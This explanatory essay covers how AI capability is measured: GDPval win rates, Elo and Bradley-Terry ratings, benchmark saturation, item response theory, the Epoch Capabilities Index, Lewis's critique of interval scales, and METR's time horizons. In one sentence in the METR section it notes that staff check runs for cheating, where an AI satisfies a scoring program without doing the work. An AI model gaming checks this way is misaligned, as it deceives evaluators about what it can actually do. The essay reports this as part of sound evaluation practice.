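A win rate cannot exceed 100%, and noisy judges can keep it well below that. Patwardhan and colleagues still list having no "upper limit" as an advantage of GDPval's win rate, because they argue that evaluators can change the opponent. Once AI models beat the human experts too often, evaluators can replace the experts' work with a strong model's. The win rate against an equally strong opponent is 50%, which leaves room to measure further progress.

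Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the GDPval tasks but compares AI models with one another and turns the results into Elo ratings, which have no fixed maximum. The top models are still hard to tell apart on this open-ended scale. In November 2026, the top six entries had ratings between 1830 and 1866, each with a margin of error of 22 to 27 points either way. A gap of 36 Elo points means that the stronger model wins about 55% of its comparisons with the weaker one.

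The score also no longer uses human experts as its reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the work of human experts at about 1000 points. Artificial Analysis now fixes the scale by giving the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. A rating of 1866 therefore compares a system with other AI models and doesn't show how far it is from human experts.

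Changing the opponent doesn't make the judges more accurate. If they recognise the better work only 82% of the time, an AI whose work is better on every task will score at most about 270 Elo points above its opponent. The tasks also limit how well scores can separate systems. One task is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band. Once two models both place every microphone and monitor correctly, the judge has little left to compare except the look of the page.

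Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of multi-week office projects, but about 45 points below it on the shorter GDPval tasks. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. We can't tell from the rating alone whether Astra did less thorough work on these tasks or the judges preferred longer, more elaborate work to equally good but simpler work.

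### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based tests of language models and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. They compared the best model's score on each test, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The standard error is the typical gap that chance would produce between two equally good models. If the top five models have identical scores, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the standard error, the index is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or above as high. The index doesn't measure how close the models are to 100%, so five models that all score 30% would also get an index of 1. The researchers prefer to call this "stagnation", though, when models are stuck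 well short of the ceiling.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one technical choice. Very large tests have tiny standard errors, and to keep these from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would count as 14. The five best scores in OpenAI's table then give an index of about 0.90, on the border between high and very high, but using all 198 questions lowers it to 0.22, which counts as low. When the researchers repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, though their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how tests rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

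Of the tests more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend was weak enough to be chance. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 tests had secret questions, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which gets smaller as the number of questions grows.

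Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. The researchers give ARC-AGI as an example of a test that had not saturated, but its first version, ARC-AGI-1, soon did. In OpenAI's September table, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on it.

A test can saturate without being flawed. If its questions are sound and cover the skill well, many models scoring near 100% may simply mean that AI can now do the task.

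### What correct answers still show

The best argument for keeping saturated tests is that they also show how a model reaches its answers. Two models may fix the same bug, one in two steps and the other after trying a dozen other repairs. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, examines whether such differences can predict how well a model does on harder questions.

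The researchers recreated saturation from past results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as a reference for the next. Questions that the three best reference models had all answered correctly formed the easy set, and the rest formed the hard set. The prediction methods received only transcripts (full records of a model's work) in which the model had solved an easy question, so they couldn't use the number of correct answers. The researchers then compared the predictions with each new model's ability on the hard set, which they estimated with item response theory, a statistical method that calculates systems' ability and questions' difficulty together.

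The most accurate method was to have an AI judge read two transcripts side by side and assess which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Other methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts or scoring each one separately, did not clearly beat the baseline.

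The fivefold figure overstates the improvement because it compares squared errors. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to improve on, because it assigned every new model the average ability of the older reference models, although new models are usually better. Adding the usual half-year of progress to that average would probably also give more accurate predictions than the baseline.

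The improvement was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity. Errors also fell in science and mathematics, but that could have been due to chance. Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning, and removing it made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a drawback because companies that don't release their models' weights usually hide the reasoning too. Even without any reasoning, though, the method beat the baseline on coding tasks for all six closed-weight models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

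The method failed badly in mathematics when the researchers applied it to models from early 2025. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were coming out then, but most of the reference models, from late 2024, were of the older kind. The method placed five reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units below their measured ability. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for those five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same months. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge cut the error only to 3.37. Transcripts from a saturated test can thus help to rank new models that work much like the old ones, but an evaluator who relied on them in early 2025 would have missed most of the jump in mathematical ability.

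## What "twice as good as a human" could mean

Even when scores are well below a test's maximum, the test may show that an AI is better than people without showing how much better. Phrases like "twice as good as a human" and "faster progress than last year" compare amounts, so whether they mean anything depends on the kind of scale the test uses.

### Order, gaps and ratios

Labeling three bowls of water cold, warm and hot by touch uses an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Numbering the bowls 1, 2 and 3 adds no information, since 1, 5 and 100 would express the same order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences in number represent equal differences in temperature. An increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as one from 20 to 30.

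Water at 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5% hotter than water at 10 degrees, even though 20 is twice 10. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The ratios differ because Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different, arbitrary places. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, which makes it a ratio scale. The 3.5% comes from comparing the two temperatures in kelvin, about 293 and 283.

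Saying that an AI is better than a person requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that it improved as much this year as last year requires an interval scale, and saying that it is twice as good as a person requires a ratio scale.

Exam marks are a ratio scale for correct answers but not for mathematical ability, so a pupil who gets 6 questions right isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics than a classmate who gets 4. Suppose the exam has 10 questions, and the first pupil also answered the 4 that the classmate got right. If the teacher had left out those 4, the result would have been 2 against 0, and the first pupil would look infinitely better. If the teacher had instead added ten easy questions that both could answer, it would have been 16 against 14, a lead of 14%. The pupils' knowledge and their order are the same in every case, but the ratio of their marks changes with the choice of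 questions.

Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that nearly all measures of AI have this problem. He separates two links, one between the test result and the thing tested, and one between the thing tested and the thing we care about. Both must be very tight before we can infer a ratio in ability from a ratio in the results. They are tight in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, but loose in football. The greatest footballers may win many times as many championships as ordinary professionals without running ten times faster or kicking the ball ten times harder.

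### Ratings from wins and losses

Competitive games are the main case where "twice as good" can have an exact meaning. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive number for strength, *s*, and sets the chance that player A beats player B at

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 3 in six games out of nine, so the odds are 2 to 1. The odds are always the ratio of the two strengths, so doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. A player of strength zero would lose every game, which makes strength a ratio scale with a true zero.

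An Elo rating *R* is the logarithm of this strength, stretched by 400 and shifted by a constant *c*:

$$R = 400 \log_{10} s + c, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{s_B}{s_A} = 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by $s_A$ and substituting this ratio gives the usual Elo formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score |
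|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

In chess a draw counts as half a win, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 out of 100 games. The constant *c* is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A player rated 2,800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1,400. A gain of about 120 rating points doubles a player's strength, whatever their starting rating.

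Even this exact meaning of "twice as good" depends on the contest. A player who wins two games out of three, with no draws, will win a best-of-three match about 74% of the time, so the odds rise from 2:1 to nearly 3:1 without any change in skill. Luck makes the better player win less reliably at backgammon than at chess, so rating gaps are smaller in backgammon.

Outside games, people rarely care about winning as such. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1. Lewis points out that this doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming, since it may have been slightly better each time.

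### Chess engines that never lose

Elo ratings let us compare chess players who have never met, because a chain of results connects them. That chain breaks between people and the best engines. If an engine wins all 1,000 of its games against a grandmaster, the best-fitting rating gap is infinite. Under the 5% threshold used earlier for a perfect score on GDPval, the gap could be anything above about 1,000 points. A million straight wins would raise that minimum to about 2,200 but still set no maximum.

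Engines get their ratings by playing other engines. We could add 500 points to every engine's rating without contradicting the result of any of those games, so the gap between human and engine ratings is close to arbitrary.

The gaps among the engines are also hard to interpret. Losing at a high level takes a clear mistake, and as Lewis notes, the top engines don't make any, so they mostly draw. To get more decisive games, organisers start them from positions where one side already has an advantage. Suppose two engines play 100 games from the normal starting position, and the better one wins 2 and draws 98. It scores 51%, a gap of about 7 Elo points. From unbalanced positions, the same engine might win 30, lose 10 and draw 60, which gives it a score of 60% and a gap of about 70 points. Both figures are correct for the games played, but neither is the "true" gap in chess ability.

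The engines are certainly superhuman, but there is no good answer to the question of how many times better than a person they are.

### A test as a series of matches

Item response theory, which LASR Labs and its partners used to estimate models' ability on hard questions, treats a test much like a chess tournament. Each question is an opponent, and a correct answer is a win. In the simplest version, which has one parameter per question, a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

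$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - \theta}}$$

This is the Elo formula with *e* in place of 10 and without the factor of 400. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

We can apply it to the two pupils if we assume that their ten questions were equally difficult and that their marks reflect their true chances. The first pupil's odds of a correct answer were 6 to 4 and the classmate's were 4 to 6, so the first pupil's odds were 2.25 times as high. The model predicts that this ratio will hold on questions of any difficulty:

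| Questions | First pupil | Classmate | Ratio of marks | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units easier | 96.8% | 93.1% | 1.04 | 2.25 |
| Original | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 units harder | 6.9% | 3.2% | 2.16 | 2.25 |

The model measures success at answering questions, so the 2.25 does not show that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at mathematics. If that pupil takes a degree in the subject and the classmate gives it up, we cannot tell from the 2.25 how far apart they really were.

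The constant ratio also requires every question to separate strong and weak pupils equally sharply. Real questions vary, and a badly worded one may barely separate them. Statisticians therefore often add a second parameter, discrimination, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains as the rate at which the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. An extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 if a question's discrimination is 1, and by 7.4 if it is 2, so the ratio between two people's odds changes from question to question.

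### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the two-parameter formula to combine many benchmarks into one index of AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats each benchmark as a single question and each percentage score as the chance of getting it right. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

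Here $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the discrimination is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has high discrimination, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

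Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so a computer adjusts its estimates of them until the predicted scores are close to the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests, just as chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents.

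The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the discriminations. The Rosetta Stone paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is about 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's scale but 15% above it on the public index, so neither percentage measures how much better it is.

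Such changes of scale do not affect how the gaps between models compare. In the Rosetta Stone results, OpenAI's o1-mini is slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is slightly less than halfway in *Interpreting ECI*, which uses values from a somewhat different set of scores.

To make its index scores concrete, Epoch AI converts them back into expected benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index score of 130, scored 7% on a set of high-school competition problems and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% and 25%. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

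### Human experts on the index

For *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group of people as if it were another model. On the original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.81 in this analysis, the groups came out as follows:

| Group of people | Human scores used | Position on the scale |
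|---|---|---|
| Top performers | 2 | 4.53 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2 | 2.97 |
| Domain experts | 3 | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | 4 | 1.54 |
| Average humans | 3 | 0.55 |

The positions are less exact than they look, because each is based on so few scores. There were only two scores for top performers, both 90%. One came from the best human player on GeoBench, a test with images, and the other from a student with three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In its follow-up, the Lab listed the same student as a domain expert.

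The committee's position also depends on two scores. One is the pooled score of the eight FrontierMath teams at MIT, 35%. The other, 79.6% on a finance test, is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another. That rate measures how consistent the experts were, and it's not clear that it belongs on the same scale as a model's score.

The Lab got this sensible-looking order only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that people find easy and AI models used to do badly on. With all 38, average humans ranked above domain experts. This happened because researchers had given average humans mostly the easy tests and experts mostly difficult science tests, and the index gave a lot of credit for success on tests that AI models did badly on.

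Above 4.53, there is no human group to compare a model with. A model at 6 would be about as far above the top performers, in index units, as they are above the committee, but nobody knows what a person at that level could do. The index also becomes less precise at higher scores because few benchmarks are hard enough. Anthropic keeps an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's system card, reports that most of these benchmarks are below the level of Claude Mythos Preview. This makes the model's position more uncertain.

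The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), calls a single scale for humans and AI "arguably quite objectionable" and estimates four separate abilities instead. As of late August, the leading models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and roughly level with skilled generalists at long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles they were above average humans but below experts, though GPT-6 Astra may have changed that in September. An overall score of "twice as good" would have to average areas where the models lead with areas where they trail.

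Estimating more abilities also requires more data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the analysis didn't produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

### Lewis's case against measuring the gaps

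Lewis begins by noting that claims about the size or speed of progress need at least an interval scale. When we say that AI progress is speeding up or stalling, we are comparing the gap between one pair of models with the gap between another.

His next premise is that benchmark scores don't supply such a scale. A higher score usually means a better model, but an extra point can mean a large or small gain in ability. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie between 99% and 99.999%. For scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% may matter more than all later gains. Elo ratings avoid this problem by measuring the odds of winning, but that is the wrong quantity for most work.

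Lewis argues that the size of the gaps on the index comes from an assumption. Epoch AI's S-shaped curve treats the step from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to the step from 88% to 95%. The Rosetta Stone paper also tests a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the first step more than three times as large as the second. Both fit the data about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. Lewis considers this a minor problem on its own, because the overall picture hardly changes.

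He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could raise *e* to each of these powers and use 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 instead. If we bend the benchmarks' curves to match, every predicted score stays the same, but steady progress becomes rapid acceleration. Only the assumption about the curves' shape rules out the second set of numbers. Statistical methods that drop this assumption, and require only that better models score higher, recover the order of the models but not the gaps between them. Choosing benchmarks that all satisfy the simple one-parameter statistical model would give real intervals, but these would measure differences in success at answering questions.

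Researchers also keep writing new benchmarks to separate the current models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models appeared around then, but so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply on average. He suggests that the shift towards testing what the new models did best could explain some or all of the acceleration, although he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

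Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, where Lewis's explanation would predict no acceleration. But WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that kind of work. The data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test may have missed a change. Both explanations fit the results so far.

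Lewis concludes that the available measures can put AI systems in order but can't fix the size of the gaps between them.

### What a good order is worth

Epoch AI defends the index as linear, saying that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. This works as a definition of a unit, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection to treating the index as a measure of intelligence, because there is no separate measure of impressiveness to check it against.

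A better defence of the index is that people can use it to make predictions and test them. They can extend its trend by a year, convert the result into an expected FrontierMath score, and later compare that with the actual score. The trend is straight on one scale and curved on another, but past data can show which scale forecasts best. In the Rosetta Stone analysis, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, although the equation contains no dates. When the researchers left out random sets of benchmarks, the estimate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. A straight line fitted to models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year. A scale with this record is useful for planning, even if its units have no deeper meaning.

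Some statements that sound like measurements of a gap depend only on the order of the models' scores and their release dates. *Interpreting ECI* puts DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 about one point below o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. R1 was therefore at least five months behind, and this would still be true if we stretched or bent the scale without changing the order of the two models. But the order itself is uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a lead of one point could easily be chance.

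The order of two models is more certain when they are further apart. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A much smaller second factor distinguishes Claude models, which were good at computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

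Lewis's conclusion may also be a little too strong. He accepts that people can sometimes rank gaps without a scale, as when they judge that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Hardly anyone would say that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was bigger than all earlier progress in AI. Each such judgment rules out some ways of stretching the scale, and enough of them would narrow down the size of the gaps. Temperature measurement once had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings until better theory and instruments resolved the difference. Lewis doubts that this will happen soon for AI, because different measures show progress with entirely different shapes and there are few fixed points like freezing and boiling.

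For now, he recommends asking narrower questions with concrete answers. "Twice as good as a radiologist" has no clear meaning, but "half as many missed tumours on the same scans" has one, because a count of missed tumours has a true zero. The time a person needs to finish a task also has a true zero, although Lewis argues that time, too, may be a distorted measure of ability.

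## Human working time as a measure of AI capability

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI in hours and minutes of human work. An accompanying chart plotted the horizons of language models against their release dates. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

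### How METR calculates a horizon

METR begins with a set of 228 tasks, as of the version it used in early 2026. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether the result is a success.

Skilled people then make timed attempts at the tasks, usually about four per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is the *n*th root of their product, where *n* is the number of successful attempts.

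Suppose four people try a task. Three succeed, in 60, 90 and 135 minutes, and the fourth gives up. The task's length is

$$\sqrt[3]{60 \times 90 \times 135} = 90 \text{ minutes}$$

The geometric mean limits the effect of one very slow person. If the slowest success had taken nine hours instead of 135 minutes, the ordinary average would have been 230 minutes and the geometric mean 143. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

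Next, the AI attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, where the AI satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. How long the AI takes isn't part of the calculation.

Finally, a computer fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the AI's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

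Imagine an AI that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 16-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 256-minute tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Going from 16 to 256 minutes takes four doublings, and the odds fall by a factor of 16, so each doubling halves them:

| Human time | AI's odds of success | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
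| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is 64 minutes, with $\alpha$ about 4.16 and $\beta$ about 0.69 in the formula. The same curve gives the AI a 42% chance on the 90-minute task. With 228 tasks, no curve passes through every point, so the computer finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that fit best. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts about as much as four unrelated tasks.

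METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this AI is 16 minutes. A 99% horizon would be more useful to anyone who needs reliable work, but for this AI it would be about 39 seconds. METR would need many very short tasks to measure it, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

The formula doesn't explain why AI systems fail on longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It also applied a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats METR's horizons as summaries that depend on the human baseline and the kind of task.

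### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, not how long an AI can work alone. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less information. An agent can also run all night on a task that takes a person ten minutes and still fail it.

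An AI with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks doesn't have the same chance on each one, because much of what it can do depends on something other than length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. An AI's repeated attempts at one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent attempts with the fitted probabilities would have done so only about 60% of the time.

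A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of somebody's job, either. METR's testers start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If a repair takes a newcomer two hours and the engineer who wrote the code 20 minutes, METR's method would count it as a two-hour task. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

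A long task, as METR uses the term, is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Long tasks are hard to write and expensive to time, and METR began to run short of them in 2026.

### Running out of long tasks

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the original 14. It estimated the lengths of the other 26.

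The extra tasks still made the scores of strong models more precise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new collection, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. But some older scores changed a lot, even though the models were the same. A version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time for models released since 2023 also shortened, from 165 days to 131.

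A month later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, compared with about four times for Opus 4.5. If horizons double every 131 days, the interval covers nearly 16 months of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12 hours literally. She cited the small number of very long tasks, the guesswork in estimating how long they take humans, and the nearly saturated benchmark.

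To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI fails. Cotra's essay reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, which leaves only five it never solved. If two of those five had faulty scoring programs, METR would have little evidence of where the model's ability runs out.

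METR put the next leading model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added the model to its chart in May, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The replacement adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months.

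The new figures are roughly consistent with the spring ones. A horizon of 16 hours in May, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 35 hours by September, when OpenAI announced Astra. This is a loose check because the 16 hours was a minimum.

The reliability of the work-week figure depends on how well METR knows the length of its longest tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Timing people on all of them would be very expensive. Four attempts at a single 40-hour task would take about a month of an engineer's time, even if all four succeeded.

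Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train AI effectively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but it is much harder to check a choice of research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

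These tasks require human judges, which the original method avoided. A researcher might overlook a good test design, much as GDPval's graders sometimes disagreed about which piece of work was better. But if the designs were good, researchers making random errors of that kind would probably still accept a few. Accepting none is therefore fairly strong evidence that the designs were poor, unless METR's staff shared a bias against them.

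### Is every doubling the same size?

On METR's chart, an increase in an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes the task harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and instead estimated the shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A typical 20-minute task was barely harder for an AI than a typical 3-minute one, so AI systems needed much less improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

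They checked their two statistical models by hiding about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting which of the hidden tasks each AI would complete. On all 12 measures, both models predicted better than an improved version of METR's formula in which all AIs share the same $\beta$. For most AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and it came mainly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The correction therefore matters more for interpreting the progress of 2023 and 2024 than for judging whether recent scores are right.

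The longest tasks in the old collection took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty again barely rises between tasks that take a day and tasks that take a week, a small improvement could take an AI from 16 hours to 40. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, the same jump would be more impressive than it looks on the chart.

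### What is growing exponentially?

Lewis, who doubts that any index can measure the gaps between AI systems, suggests that the exponential growth may come from the way human time rises with difficulty. Suppose we could grade tasks in equal steps of difficulty, and each step doubled the time a person needs. An AI that gained one step every four months would then double its horizon every four months, even though its ability rose at a constant rate. If each step added one hour instead, the same AI's horizon would also rise at a constant rate.

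METR's formula shows how this could happen. The horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is fixed and the ability $\alpha$ grows by equal amounts, the horizon grows by equal multiples. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, in the abstract units of item response theory. When they rescaled these abilities and raised two to the power of each, the results almost exactly matched METR's horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit). The same data can therefore show an exponential rise in human time or a linear rise in ability.

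METR found that, on data up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. This is good evidence about how horizons grow, but no curve fitted to them can answer Lewis's objection, which concerns what that growth implies about ability.

The answer doesn't matter for some purposes. A software company that wants to know when AI will be able to take on month-long projects cares about human time because it pays for its employees' time.

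### The people who failed

METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed, which makes some tasks look shorter than they are. In the earlier example, three people succeeded in 60, 90 and 135 minutes and a fourth gave up. If the fourth gave up after four hours, that person would have needed longer than that to finish, so the geometric mean for all four people would be at least 115 minutes instead of 90.

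ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimates of human time could also be consistently too high or too low. An error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could really be from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

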